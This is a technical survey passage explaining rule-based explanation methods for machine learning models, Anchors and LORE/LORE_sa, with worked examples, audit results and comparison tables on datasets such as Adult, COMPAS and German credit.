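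### Checking anchors with solvers

Ignatiev and colleagues trained boosted trees on five datasets, with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3. They generated an anchor for every distinct record and used the solver to look for a counterexample to each anchor. If the solver found one, they repaired the anchor. Otherwise, they tried to shorten it.

| Dataset | Distinct records | Anchors with a counterexample | Average conditions in the anchor | Average after repair or shortening |
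|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending Club | 4,414 | 3.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 778 | 84.4% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 1,000 | 99.7% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Lending Club was the only dataset on which most anchors held everywhere. The model trained on it was also the easiest to explain, since a proven rule needed only 1.4 conditions on average. On German credit, a proven rule needed about four times as many conditions as the anchor.

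The team also treated the main features in LIME's explanations as rules. These rules had counterexamples less often than anchors did on every dataset except Lending Club. But the comparison favors LIME, because the team used as many LIME features as a proven rule needed, which was usually more than the anchor had.

One counterexample is enough for a rule to fail this audit, so the percentages don't show how many exceptions each rule has. In *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019) estimated how common the exceptions are with a model counter, a program that counts the inputs satisfying a logical formula. They divided the number of inputs that satisfy the rule and get the same prediction by the number that satisfy the rule. This gives the rule's precision when every combination of feature values counts equally.

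The black boxes were small binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations can only be −1 or 1. For 300 random inputs per dataset, Anchors' own estimates of precision averaged about 0.99. The model counter's estimates were lower by an average of 0.34 on Adult, 0.25 on recidivism and 0.13 on Lending Club. On Adult, that implies an average precision of about 0.65.

The team repeated the count using only inputs that differed from the instance in at most half of the features outside the rule. The average gaps shrank to 0.20, 0.21 and 0.08. Distance from the instance therefore explains part of the gap on Adult but little of it on recidivism.

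### Do these audits refute the guarantee?

An anchor with a precision of 0.95 may be wrong about one in 20 altered versions of the input, so a counterexample doesn't contradict it. Ribeiro and colleagues never promised that an anchor would hold for every input. Bassan and colleagues note that researchers often criticize rules without exceptions as too strict, and that this criticism led to probabilistic definitions, including the one used by Anchors. By that definition, the 99.4 percent figure for recidivism is not an error rate for Anchors.

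Model counting measures precision under a different distribution, so its lower figure doesn't refute the guarantee either. Anchors copies values from real records, so common combinations appear more often. Model counting gives a widowed 20-year-old with a doctorate the same weight as a much more typical person. The figure from Anchors is more relevant for describing a lender's usual applicants, but the lower figure is a serious warning for someone who wants to know what happens when they edit an input freely.

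Some counterexamples may also be impossible in reality. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) adds background knowledge to the solver so it ignores impossible combinations of features. In one of its examples, changing a person's marital status to "married" flips an income prediction, but according to the data, that status is inconsistent with the person's other features. The method can also list the background knowledge an explanation depends on, so a user can reject the explanation if any of it is wrong.

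Since these audits, researchers have proven rules for more kinds of models and made the proofs more informative. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) surveys solver methods for random forests and boosted trees that can prove that a rule holds and is minimal. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests* gives a way to list all the sufficient reasons for a random forest's decision. In the loan example, the applicant would then see both two-condition rules instead of only one.

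Even a proven rule may cover inputs that only just receive the predicted class. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) addresses this for gradient-boosted trees by finding the score closest to the decision boundary among all inputs that satisfy a rule. The user can require a rule for which this score is above a chosen level.

These methods need a mathematical description of the model, which a user who can only send queries doesn't have. Anchors doesn't need one, but *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) points out that Anchors offers no guarantee about the size of its rules.

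### When two anchors conflict

Two valid anchors with different predictions can apply to the same input. In the loan population where 96 percent of low-income applicants are young or jobless, "low income, therefore deny" has a precision of 0.96 among real applicants, and "older and employed, therefore grant" has a precision of 1. An older low-income applicant with a job satisfies both rules. The model grants the loan, but someone who knew only the two rules and that both met a threshold of 0.95 couldn't tell which to follow.

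Such overlaps can't be large if both precisions refer to the same distribution. Every input in the overlap is an exception to one of the two rules, so

P(overlap) ≤ (1 − τ) × (cov(A) + cov(B)).

In the example, the rules cover 50 and 25 percent of applicants, so at most 3.75 percent could satisfy both, and 2 percent actually do. The limit doesn't apply directly when Anchors uses a different perturbation distribution for each instance, as it does with text and images.

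Ribeiro and colleagues consider conflicts unlikely, partly because anchors have high precision. Their procedure for selecting several anchors to summarize a model also favors rules that overlap little. If a conflict occurs, they recommend alerting the user, investigating further and perhaps raising the precision threshold. At a threshold of 0.97, {low income} would no longer qualify as an anchor, and the conflict above would disappear.

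### Rules that agree with every past case

Conflicts matter more when people can compare their decisions. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) describes a customer who is told to change her income and her number of open accounts, while another customer with the same income and number of accounts got a loan. The model may have treated them differently because of other features, but the decision looks unfair to the first customer.

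Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, propose globally consistent rules. A rule is globally consistent if the model makes the same prediction for every record in a dataset that satisfies the rule. For example, *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) explains one applicant's high-risk prediction with two conditions: an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving-credit burden above 73. The model predicted high risk for all 700 people in the data who met both.

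To find such a rule, Rudin and Shaposhnik take all past records with the opposite prediction and look for the fewest conditions such that each of these records fails at least one, which is a set cover problem. In the loan model, "low income" excludes every successful applicant with a higher income. Some older low-income applicants with jobs also got loans, and adding either "young" or "jobless" excludes them.

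For continuous features, the method starts with the instance's own values as limits, then loosens them to include more past records, stopping before it includes one with the opposite prediction. The method doesn't require binning, which Rudin and Shaposhnik advise against where possible.

The method was tested on 9,871 applications for home equity credit from the credit-scoring company FICO, using several kinds of models. With continuous features, the rules had an average of 2.14 conditions and matched an average of 1,020 past records. The method found each rule in under 30 seconds. However, about one in ten rules matched no more than 29 records.

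A globally consistent rule has no exceptions in the dataset, but the next applicant who matches it could still get a different prediction. If someone had chosen a rule in advance and then found 700 matching records with no exceptions, they could be 95 percent confident that its true exception rate was below 0.43 percent. With 13 matching records, the limit would be about 21 percent. Even these limits are too optimistic here, because the method chooses rules for having no exceptions in the data.

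Two consistent rules with different predictions can't both match the same past record, but a new applicant could still satisfy both. If the data contained no older low-income applicants with jobs, {low income} would be globally consistent until the first one applied. The rules describe patterns in the model's predictions, so they can also mention features that the model doesn't use. Rudin and Shaposhnik therefore call them "summary-explanations".

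In *Explaining with Greater Support*, Peng, Dai and colleagues (2023) note that consistent rules, which allow no exceptions, can be complex, match few records or not exist at all when the dataset is large. They propose q-consistent rules, which need to agree with only a share q of the matching records. At q = 0.95, this share is the same as an anchor's 95 percent precision threshold, but it is measured on past records instead of altered copies of the instance.

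## Which words does Anchors pick out of a text?

An anchor for a text is a list of words, which readers will probably assume are the words the model relied on. For example, Anchors picked "great", "not", "bad" and "fine" from a restaurant review that the model classified as positive. With a large neural network, it is hard to check whether the chosen words really mattered. In *A Sea of Words*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) therefore ran Anchors on models simple enough that they already knew which words mattered. The chosen words mostly made sense, but Anchors sometimes left out a word that the prediction depended on or included one that had no effect on it.

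### What the analysis assumes

Lopardo and colleagues study an exhaustive version of Anchors, which checks every possible rule instead of using the bandit search. It selects the shortest rule with a precision of at least τ. If several are equally short, it selects the most precise, and it breaks any remaining ties at random.

The models have two classes and see a text only as TF-IDF values (term frequency–inverse document frequency). A word's value is the number of times it occurs in the text, multiplied by

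v = ln((N + 1)/(n + 1)) + 1,

where N is the number of texts in a reference collection and n is the number that contain the word. In a collection of 1,000 reviews, v is 6.30 for a word found in four of them and 1.69 for a word found in half. Word order has no effect on such a model.

The analysis also assumes that Anchors replaces words with a fixed placeholder. Ribeiro and colleagues described replacing them with similar words in 2018, but the code they released doesn't offer that option and uses the placeholder by default. Alibi also uses the placeholder by default, according to Seldon's *anchor text*. A TF-IDF model has no entry for the placeholder, so replacing a word is the same as deleting it.

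Lopardo and colleagues checked whether the exhaustive version resembles the released code by comparing the anchors from the two using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of words two anchors share divided by the number of distinct words across both. Two four-word anchors with three words in common have an overlap of 3/5, or 0.6. On restaurant reviews, which average 11 words, the overlap was between 0.87 and 1 for five types of model. On Yelp reviews, which average 133 words, it was 1 for the two simplest types and between 0.68 and 0.75 for the others. Results for the exhaustive version are therefore a better guide to the released code's output on short texts than on long ones.

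### A coin flip for every word

To test a rule, the released code makes many copies of the text. For each word outside the rule, it picks a random number and replaces the word in that many copies. Lopardo and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to replacing each such word in each copy independently with probability 1/2.

A typical copy of the text loses about half of the words outside the rule. Seldon's *Anchor explanations for movie sentiment* shows the effect on a negative sentence about a film that is "visually flashy but narratively opaque and emotionally vapid". One copy keeps "flashy", "narratively" and "style" but loses "opaque" and "vapid". The model labels that copy positive, so it counts against the rule.

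Anchors flips a separate coin for each occurrence of a word, whereas LIME removes all occurrences together. A word that occurs m times and isn't in the rule therefore disappears completely from a copy with probability 2^(−m), about 6 percent for four occurrences and 3 percent for five.

### How a needed word can disappear from the explanation

Suppose a model labels a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". The review to explain contains "good" once and "very" m times. The precision of each rule is the probability that both words survive in a copy:

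| Words in the rule | Precision when m = 4 | Precision when m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.469 | 0.484 |
| very | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| good | 0.9375 | 0.969 |
| very, good | 1 | 1 |

With the threshold τ at 0.95 and four occurrences of "very", only {very, good} is an anchor. A fifth "very" raises the precision of {good} above the threshold, and the exhaustive version returns {good} because it is shorter. The word "very" drops out of the explanation, although the model's prediction depends on it as much as before. Lopardo and colleagues ran the released code 100 times on each version of such a review, and the code usually did the same.

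The precision of 0.969 is correct for the altered copies, because almost all of them still contain at least one "very". But someone who reads the rule as "good, therefore positive" will be wrong about "The food was good", which the model labels negative. A higher threshold only delays the problem. At τ = 0.99, "very" drops out of the rule once the text contains it seven times.

If the model needs more than two words, the rule's precision is the product of the survival probabilities of the words it omits. The exhaustive version therefore drops the most frequent words first, even though repetition often makes a word seem important. For three needed words that occur once, five times and six times, omitting the last two gives a precision of 0.969 × 0.984, or about 0.954, so the anchor contains only the word that occurs once.

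If "very" and "good" each occurred six times, even the empty rule would have a precision of 0.969. The anchor would then be empty only because the words occur so often, even though the model needs both of them. Alibi's documentation interprets an empty anchor as a sign that no particular subset of features is necessary for the prediction, which would be incorrect in this case.

An accurate anchor can also omit a second, independent reason for the prediction. Lopardo and colleagues consider a model that labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, the exhaustive version of Anchors always returns {good}, because {not, bad} is longer.

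### Words that the model ignores

The exhaustive version of Anchors never includes a word that the model ignores. Removing such a word would shorten the rule without changing its precision, so a rule that contains it can't be the shortest.

The released code can pick words that the classifier ignores. Lopardo and colleagues gave the word "indie" a weight of zero in a logistic regression model and ran Anchors on the same review 100 times. "Indie" still appeared in four anchors. They suspect the search procedure, and its tolerance ε is one possible cause. If a rule has a precision of 0.93, adding an ignored word leaves it at 0.93. With ε at 0.1, the search can accept the resulting rule even if adding a different word would raise the precision to 1. Later rounds only add words, so "indie" stays in.

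### Linear models

A linear text classifier gives each word a weight w. It adds up w × v over all word occurrences in the text, then adds a constant b, called the intercept, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero.

In an altered copy, this total depends on many independent coin flips, so it roughly follows a normal distribution. If word j occurs m_j times in the text and a_j of those occurrences are in the rule, the total has

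- mean b + ½ Σ w_j v_j (m_j + a_j);
- variance ¼ Σ (w_j v_j)² (m_j − a_j).

The rule's precision is then approximately Φ(mean/√variance), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Lopardo and colleagues prove an upper bound on this approximation's error for rules that use at most half of the text. The bound shrinks as the number of different words grows, and in their simulations the approximation was accurate even for short texts.

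Adding an occurrence of a word to the rule raises the mean by ½ w × v and lowers the variance. Under a condition on the intercept, the exhaustive version of Anchors, applied to this approximation, adds words in decreasing order of w × v until the rule's precision reaches τ. It never includes words with negative weights.

Rare words have an advantage in this ranking. Suppose "good" has a weight of 2 and occurs in half of the 1,000 reviews, while "superb" has a weight of 1 and occurs in four. The products are 3.38 and 6.30, so "superb" enters the rule first despite its smaller weight. How often a word occurs in the review doesn't affect its rank, because fixing each occurrence adds the same amount to the mean. The rule can contain several occurrences of the same word.

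### Neural networks and gradients

A neural network behaves approximately like a linear model near a given input. Each word's weight in that linear model is the partial derivative of the network's output with respect to the word's TF-IDF value, which measures how much the output changes when that value changes slightly. Lopardo and colleagues therefore predicted that Anchors would choose the words for which this derivative multiplied by v is largest.

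They tested this on feed-forward networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers, and the linear result on logistic regression. For each positively classified review, they ran the released code ten times and compared each anchor with the same number of words from the top of the predicted ranking. The table gives the average Jaccard overlap, first for all these reviews and then for those where the model's confidence was below 0.85.

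| Model | Restaurants: all | Restaurants: below 0.85 | Yelp: all | Yelp: below 0.85 | IMDb: all | IMDb: below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 3 layers | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 10 layers | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 20 layers | 0.73 | – | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The ranking predicts the anchors fairly well for short restaurant reviews and for less confident predictions, but poorly for logistic regression on all Yelp and IMDb reviews.

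Someone with access to a network's derivatives could use this ranking to get a similar list of words much faster than by running Anchors. This method wouldn't work for a black box that only returns outputs.

The result doesn't seem to depend on the placeholder. Lopardo and colleagues repeated the test on 50 restaurant reviews with the three-layer network, using the language model BERT to fill in the missing words. The overlap was 0.83, but the anchors were longer and took ten times as long to compute.

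### Why confident predictions get arbitrary anchors

When a model is very confident, Anchors has to remove a lot of words to change the prediction. Many short rules then reach the threshold, and the choice among them is close to random.

For example, suppose a small linear model scores a review containing four words of praise, "superb", "great", "nice" and "fine", which add 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The other words add nothing, and the intercept is −0.5. The full review scores 9.5, and the prediction stays positive as long as any one of the four words remains. The empty rule has a precision of 0.9375, just short of 0.95, and adding any of the four words raises it to 1. The review therefore has four equally short, equally precise anchors. The ranking puts "superb" first, but a random choice among the anchors will agree with it only a quarter of the time.

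With an intercept of −8, the model is less confident, and the same review scores only 2. Removing any one of "superb", "great" or "nice" now changes the prediction. The only anchor with three words or fewer is {superb, great, nice}, so Anchors has to select it.

Unlike the exhaustive version, the released code doesn't search for the most precise of the shortest rules, which adds to the randomness. Lopardo and colleagues note in their shorter paper that the code isn't designed to return the best anchor.

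If Anchors returns {nice} for a confident prediction, that doesn't mean "nice" mattered more than "superb". Rerunning Anchors with different random seeds can reveal some of the other anchors it could have returned. SHAP, a popular method that assigns a weight to each feature, can also give different explanations of the same prediction, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) uses such reruns to measure this problem.

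### What carries over to language models

The coin-flip result describes how Anchors samples, so it applies to any model when the released code runs with its default settings. If a language model's prediction depends on a name that occurs five times in the text, about 97 percent of the altered copies will still contain that name at least once, so the anchor could omit it, just as it omitted "very".

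The results for linear models and gradients are harder to transfer to language models. A language model's output depends on word order, and the placeholder is part of its input, so replacing a word isn't the same as deleting it. Lopardo and colleagues conjecture that the gradient result extends to any differentiable classifier, but their networks all used TF-IDF values.

In *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions*, the same team (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) later ran Anchors on two pretrained language models, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and measured how far each model's confidence fell when they replaced the anchor's words with the placeholder. For RoBERTa on restaurant reviews, it fell by an average of 0.54, so these anchors contained words that mattered. For DistilBERT on IMDb reviews, it fell by only 0.003, as one would expect if many other words could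 support the same confident prediction. Replacing the words that LIME selected lowered DistilBERT's confidence by only 0.019, although they made up 29 percent of the review, compared with 4 percent for the anchors.

More recent work has focused on speed. In *MAnchors*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2025) ran Anchors on Llama 3, an 8-billion-parameter language model, to explain its sentiment predictions for short movie reviews. On average, an explanation took about 513 seconds and contained 4.3 words. Their method stores rough, low-precision rules from earlier explanations and adapts them to similar texts. For example, if an earlier anchor was "best", the search for a new sentence might start from "nice". The method cut the average time to 59 seconds and lengthened the average rule to 5.4 words.

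When rules are reused, the words in an anchor can also depend on which texts the program explained before. Yu and colleagues report that precision stayed nearly the same and coverage fell slightly, from 0.10 to 0.09. They didn't test whether the chosen words were the ones Llama relied on, so it's unclear how well anchors identify the important words for models of this kind.

Individual words may not be the best building blocks for such rules. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) points out that a condition on a number, such as a credit score of at least 600, is easy to define, but it is less clear what a condition on a language model's text input should look like.

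## How does LORE get a rule from a decision tree?

Anchors tests candidate rules directly on the black box, while LORE takes its rule from a small decision tree that imitates the black box near the instance. The original version, by Guidotti and colleagues, works on tables and handles two classes:

1. Generate 1,000 synthetic inputs near the instance. The black box should put half of them in the same class as the instance and half in the other class.
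2. Train a decision tree on these inputs, with the black box's predictions as labels.
3. Follow the instance's path through the tree. The conditions along the path and the class at its end form the rule.

This works only if a small tree can describe the black box near the instance. Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues (2018), in *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems*, argue that this is likely even when the model as a whole is very complicated. They reason that if the boundary between the classes were complicated around every data point, the model would probably have overfitted its training data. The argument doesn't help much if the model has overfitted, or if the boundary near the instance is unusually complicated.

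### Why the neighborhood needs both classes

Suppose the black box denies 97 percent of the inputs near an applicant. A tree that predicts denial for every input would match the black box 97 percent of the time, but it would have no conditions and so couldn't explain the decision. In a balanced neighborhood, that tree would match only half the time, and a better tree would need conditions that separate the two classes.

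Random sampling near this applicant would produce few inputs that get the loan. LORE therefore searches for both kinds of input with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects the best candidates, mixes them and alters them. It runs the algorithm twice, once for each half of the neighborhood:

1. Start with 500 copies of the instance.
2. Select the candidates with the highest fitness, a score that rewards being in the desired class and close to the instance.
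3. Apply crossover to some of them. LORE picks two candidates and two features at random and swaps the values of those features.
4. Mutate some of them by replacing feature values with random draws from each feature's distribution in the data.
5. Score the new candidates and return to step 2. Stop after ten generations.

For example, crossover could swap the job and income of a 25-year-old clerk who earns 800 and has a car with those of a 30-year-old employer who earns 2,000 and has no car. The results would be a 25-year-old employer who earns 2,000 and has a car, and a 30-year-old clerk who earns 800 and has no car. Mutation might then change the clerk's age to 27 and income to 1,000. Crossover has no effect while all the candidates are identical, so mutation has to create the first differences.

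The 2018 paper sets the crossover probability to 0.5 and the mutation probability to 0.2. *Factual and Counterfactual Explanations for Black-Box Decision Making*, a later version by Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, raises the crossover probability to 0.7. With two runs of ten generations each and 500 candidates per generation, LORE queries the black box about 10,000 times per explanation.

In tests on the German credit dataset, fitness was close to its best value after ten generations, and fidelity was almost at its maximum. A larger neighborhood made the tree more likely to classify the instance correctly but took longer to generate. Guidotti and colleagues chose a neighborhood of 1,000 inputs as a compromise.

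Mutation draws each feature separately, so it can create unlikely combinations, such as a 17-year-old with a doctorate.

### How the fitness function scores a neighbor

Write f for the black box, x for the instance, z for a candidate and d(x, z) for the distance between them, which runs from 0 to 1. When LORE is looking for neighbors in the same class as the instance, the fitness of z is

[f(z) = f(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x].

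Each square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. To find neighbors in the other class, LORE replaces the first bracket with [f(z) ≠ f(x)].

| Candidate | Fitness when seeking the same class | Fitness when seeking the other class |
|---|---|---|
| Same class, distance 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| The instance itself | 1 | 0 |
| Other class, distance 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Other class, distance 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

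A candidate's class always outweighs its distance from the instance. When LORE searches for candidates in the other class, one in that class at distance 0.8 ranks above one in the instance's class at distance 0.1. Once the search has crossed the boundary, it can therefore move closer to the instance without crossing back.

The fitness function doesn't reward inputs for approaching the boundary without crossing it. If no mutation produces an input in the other class, the search favors inputs close to the instance, and both halves of the neighborhood end up in the same class. The search therefore aims for a balance between the classes, but the fitness function can't guarantee it.

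The distance has to combine categorical features, such as job, with continuous ones, such as income. For m features, of which h are categorical, LORE uses

d(x, z) = (h/m) × (share of categorical features that differ) + ((m − h)/m) × (normalized Euclidean distance between the continuous features).

Suppose the features are age, income, job and car ownership. A neighbor has a different job from the instance but the same car ownership, and the continuous distance between them is 0.1. The total distance is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. Changing one categorical feature always adds 1/m, however similar the new category is to the old one.

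On the German credit dataset, replacing Euclidean distance with cosine distance lowered the share of instances that the tree classified like the black box from 0.966 to 0.938, but raised fidelity from 0.967 to 0.976. Rules had about two conditions with either distance. Guidotti and colleagues conclude that the choice of distance makes little difference, perhaps because the tree turns individual inputs into broader patterns.

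### Reading the rule off the tree

Each path from the top of a decision tree to a final prediction is a rule. In an example from the 2018 paper, the black box denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk who earns 800, and LORE's tree has seven paths:

| Conditions on the path | Prediction |
|---|---|
| age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900 | deny |
| age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | grant |
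| age at most 17, other job | deny |
| age 18 to 25, other job | grant |
| age above 25, income at most 1,500, clerk | deny |
| age above 25, income at most 1,500, other job | grant |
| age above 25, income above 1,500 | grant |

The applicant follows the first path, so the explanation is "age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900, therefore deny". LORE also chooses its counterfactual rules from the paths in this tree that end in "grant".

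Every input follows exactly one path through a decision tree, so two rules from the same tree can't conflict. But LORE trains a new tree for each instance, and rules from different trees can overlap and give different predictions.

A path can also contain conditions that the prediction doesn't need, and LORE doesn't remove them. The earlier loan model denies applicants who have a low income or no job. A tree might split on the job first and the income second. For a low-income applicant with a job, the path then gives "has a job, low income, therefore deny", although {low income} is enough. The extra condition makes the rule narrower, and a reader might think that having a job counted against the applicant.

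### How a LORE rule differs from an anchor

A decision tree sets its own thresholds, so LORE doesn't need to sort continuous features into bins first. In the earlier example, the model refuses everyone with an income below 1,000. With bin edges at 900 and 1,500, Anchors had no valid rule for an applicant who earns 950. LORE's tree can place a threshold between the two neighbors closest to the real cutoff. If their incomes are 990 and 1,020, the threshold will fall between them, and the applicant gets a nearly perfect rule. Generating more neighbors around the boundary is likely to make the threshold more accurate.

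For one applicant in the German credit dataset, LORE's rule included "credit amount above 836", a threshold taken from the tree. The anchor for the same applicant used a loan duration between 0 and 18 months, a range set by the bins.

LORE has several settings, including the size of the neighborhood, the number of generations and the two probabilities used by the genetic algorithm, although Guidotti and colleagues call it "parameter-free". More importantly, LORE doesn't require a rule to reach a minimum precision, and it never checks with new queries how often the rule holds for the black box.

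The tree can even assign the instance a different class than the black box does. The 2018 version of LORE then returns a rule for the tree's class, which explains a decision the black box didn't make. An anchor always predicts the black box's class for the instance.

Fidelity is only a rough guide to how far to trust the tree. LORE calculates it on the same neighbors it used to train the tree, so the figure tends to be too high for new inputs. Fidelity is also an average over the whole tree, and the rule can be less accurate than that average. If the tree disagrees with the black box on 50 of 1,000 neighbors, its fidelity is 0.95. But if the rule covers 200 neighbors and all 50 errors are among them, the rule's precision is only 0.75.

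Balancing the neighborhood also changes the meaning of precision. Suppose a rule for denial covers 80 percent of the denied neighbors and 4 percent of the granted ones. In a balanced neighborhood, its precision is 0.80/0.84, or about 0.95. If the black box denies only 20 percent of real applicants in the area, and the rule covers the same share of each class, its precision among those applicants is 0.16/0.192, or about 0.83. A LORE rule and an anchor with the same reported precision may therefore differ in reliability in practice.

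### Do the genetic algorithm and the local tree help?

Guidotti and colleagues tested LORE on Adult, COMPAS and German credit, with a support vector machine, a random forest and a neural network as black boxes. They used 80 percent of each dataset to train the black boxes and explained predictions for the rest. Their measures include:

- hit rate, the share of instances that the tree and the black box put in the same class;
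- fidelity on the neighborhood used to train the tree;
- rule fidelity, which counts only the inputs that satisfy the rule.

Both fidelity measures are F1 scores, not percentages of agreement. The table compares LORE's neighborhoods with four simpler kinds, using results averaged over the datasets and black boxes.

| Neighborhood | Hit rate | Fidelity | Rule fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (LORE) | 0.962 | 0.993 | 0.959 |
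| 100 nearest real records | 0.924 | 0.855 | 0.894 |
| Nearest records plus random inputs | 0.946 | 0.904 | 0.920 |
| The same, reduced to selected inputs | 0.916 | 0.869 | 0.870 |
| The same, balanced by oversampling | 0.968 | 0.965 | 0.953 |

The genetic algorithm had the highest fidelity, but random inputs balanced by oversampling came close and had a slightly higher hit rate. Oversampling copies inputs from the rarer class until the classes are the same size. This step alone raised the fidelity of the random neighborhoods from 0.904 to 0.965, about two thirds of the way to LORE's score. Much of LORE's advantage over plain random sampling may therefore come from balanced classes.

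The scores in the fidelity columns aren't strictly comparable, because each tree is tested on different inputs. A tree will score well on a neighborhood that is easy to imitate, even if that neighborhood represents the black box poorly. The hit rate uses the same instances for every method, and by that measure the genetic algorithm is not clearly better than balanced random sampling. LORE's hit rate also means that about 4 percent of its trees put the instance in the wrong class.

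The second experiment compared LORE's local trees with a single global tree, trained on all the test records and used for every explanation.

| Dataset | Tree | Hit rate | Fidelity | Rule fidelity | Average depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | local | 0.942 | 0.992 | 0.937 | 4.7 |
| COMPAS | global | 0.902 | 0.935 | 0.857 | 12 |
| German credit | local | 0.925 | 0.988 | 0.920 | 5.0 |
| German credit | global | 0.880 | 0.571 | 0.824 | 6 |

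A tree's depth is the largest number of conditions on any path, so a global tree for COMPAS can produce rules with up to 12 conditions. On Adult, the average depth was 4.2 for local trees and 12 for the global one. The hit rates differ by only about four percentage points, so the main benefits of a local tree are shorter rules and a closer imitation of the black box near the instance being explained. The comparison on German credit is uneven, because the global tree had only 200 training records, while each local tree had 1,000 synthetic ones.

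### Why a single tree is unstable

LORE trains its decision tree on a new random neighborhood each time it runs, and a small change in this data can produce a very different tree. At each step, the tree-building program chooses the condition that best separates the classes. If two conditions are almost equally good, a few different neighbors can change which one it chooses, and every condition further down may change too.

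For example, the first loan model denies low-income applicants who are young, jobless or both. Once the tree has split on income, it can separate the remaining applicants equally well by age or by job status. For an applicant with all three features, one run may therefore return {low income, young} and the next {low income, jobless}.

Guidotti and colleagues ran LORE ten times on each instance and compared which features appeared in the rules. The average Jaccard overlap was between 0.69 and 0.87, depending on the dataset and the black box.

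### How LORE_sa merges five trees

In 2022 the LORE team published a successor called LORE_sa, for "stable and actionable". It generates five neighborhoods by default, trains one tree on each and merges the trees into one. It also handles more than two classes. If the merged tree misclassifies the instance, LORE_sa starts again. This happened in 0.4 percent of cases.

The merge divides the inputs into regions at every threshold in any of the trees, then gives each region the class the trees choose by majority vote. Suppose three trees refuse applicants with incomes below 980, 1,010 and 1,040 respectively. Two of them refuse an applicant who earns 1,000, but only one refuses an applicant who earns 1,020, so the merged tree refuses everyone below 1,010. Its developers call the merge "lossless" because it preserves the trees' combined prediction for every input, though that prediction can still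 differ from the black box's.

Merging five trees with eight paths each could create up to 8^5, or 32,768, regions, although many of these combinations of paths would be impossible. The program then prunes the merged tree by removing conditions whose branches all lead to the same class.

Voting averages out differences between thresholds, but it gives no reason to prefer one rule over another when their trees make identical predictions. In the loan model, this can happen with a tree that splits on age first and one that splits on job status first.

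LORE_sa also changes the fitness function. If the black box outputs class probabilities, the search compares these instead of only checking whether the classes match. It can then reward a candidate for moving toward the decision boundary before it crosses. The disadvantage is that a close candidate that hasn't crossed can now score higher than a more distant one that has.

The developers compared LORE_sa with the original LORE and with a variant that doesn't merge the trees. The variant relabels each neighborhood with its own tree's predictions and trains one final tree on all the relabeled neighborhoods. The figures are averages over many datasets and four types of black box. Lower instability means that five runs on the same instance gave more similar explanations.

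| Measure | LORE | LORE_sa | Variant without merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.999 |
| Conditions per rule | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| Instability between runs | 0.259 | 0.107 | 0.107 |
| Coverage in the neighborhood | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Precision in the neighborhood | 0.99 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Seconds per explanation | – | 316 | 285 |

The variant is as stable between runs as LORE_sa, so the extra neighborhoods seem to matter more for stability than the merge does. Merging mainly makes the rules shorter and lets them cover more inputs, but it also makes them much less precise.

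It is unclear how precise the rules are, because the figures don't fit together well. A rule that covers 74 percent of neighbors with a precision of 0.77 misclassifies about 17 percent of all neighbors, while a fidelity of 0.992 suggests that the tree misclassifies fewer than 1 percent. Averages over different cases needn't match exactly, but the gap is large. In a separate test on Adult, COMPAS and German credit, LORE_sa's average precision was between 0.96 and 1.00.

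That test also compared genetic neighborhoods with purely random ones. The genetic algorithm raised fidelity from 0.87 to 0.99 on Adult, from 0.93 to 0.99 on COMPAS and from 0.89 to 1.00 on German credit. But random neighborhoods often gave simpler rules. For deep neural networks, their rules averaged 3.5 conditions, compared with 7.0 for the genetic algorithm.

Merging adds about 30 seconds to the average explanation, but generating the neighborhoods takes far longer. LORE_sa runs the genetic algorithm ten times, with 500 candidates and 20 generations each, so it queries the black box about 100,000 times. Running time therefore depends heavily on the black box and the dataset. With a support vector machine, LORE_sa took about 8 seconds on COMPAS and German credit and 62 seconds on Adult. The ten runs are independent, so they could be done in parallel.

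### Current software and extensions

The Python package LORE_sa, from the Pisa data-mining group KDD Lab, may not merge trees unless the user asks for it. Its page on the Python Package Index, *LORE sa*, describes version 1.1.3 from June 2026 as training one decision tree on one neighborhood. KDD Lab's *lore_sa.surrogate.DecisionTreeSurrogate* lists "supertree" as well as "decision_tree" among the possible surrogates, so anyone who wants the stability reported in 2022 should check this setting.

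Users can choose a genetic, random or mixed neighborhood. The random version is the fastest but tends to have lower fidelity. KDD Lab's *Get Started* recommends generating more neighbors if fidelity is below 0.7. More neighbors could make the rules harder to read, though. In LORE_sa's tests on COMPAS, using more than about 2,000 neighbors per tree made the rules much longer and brought little improvement.

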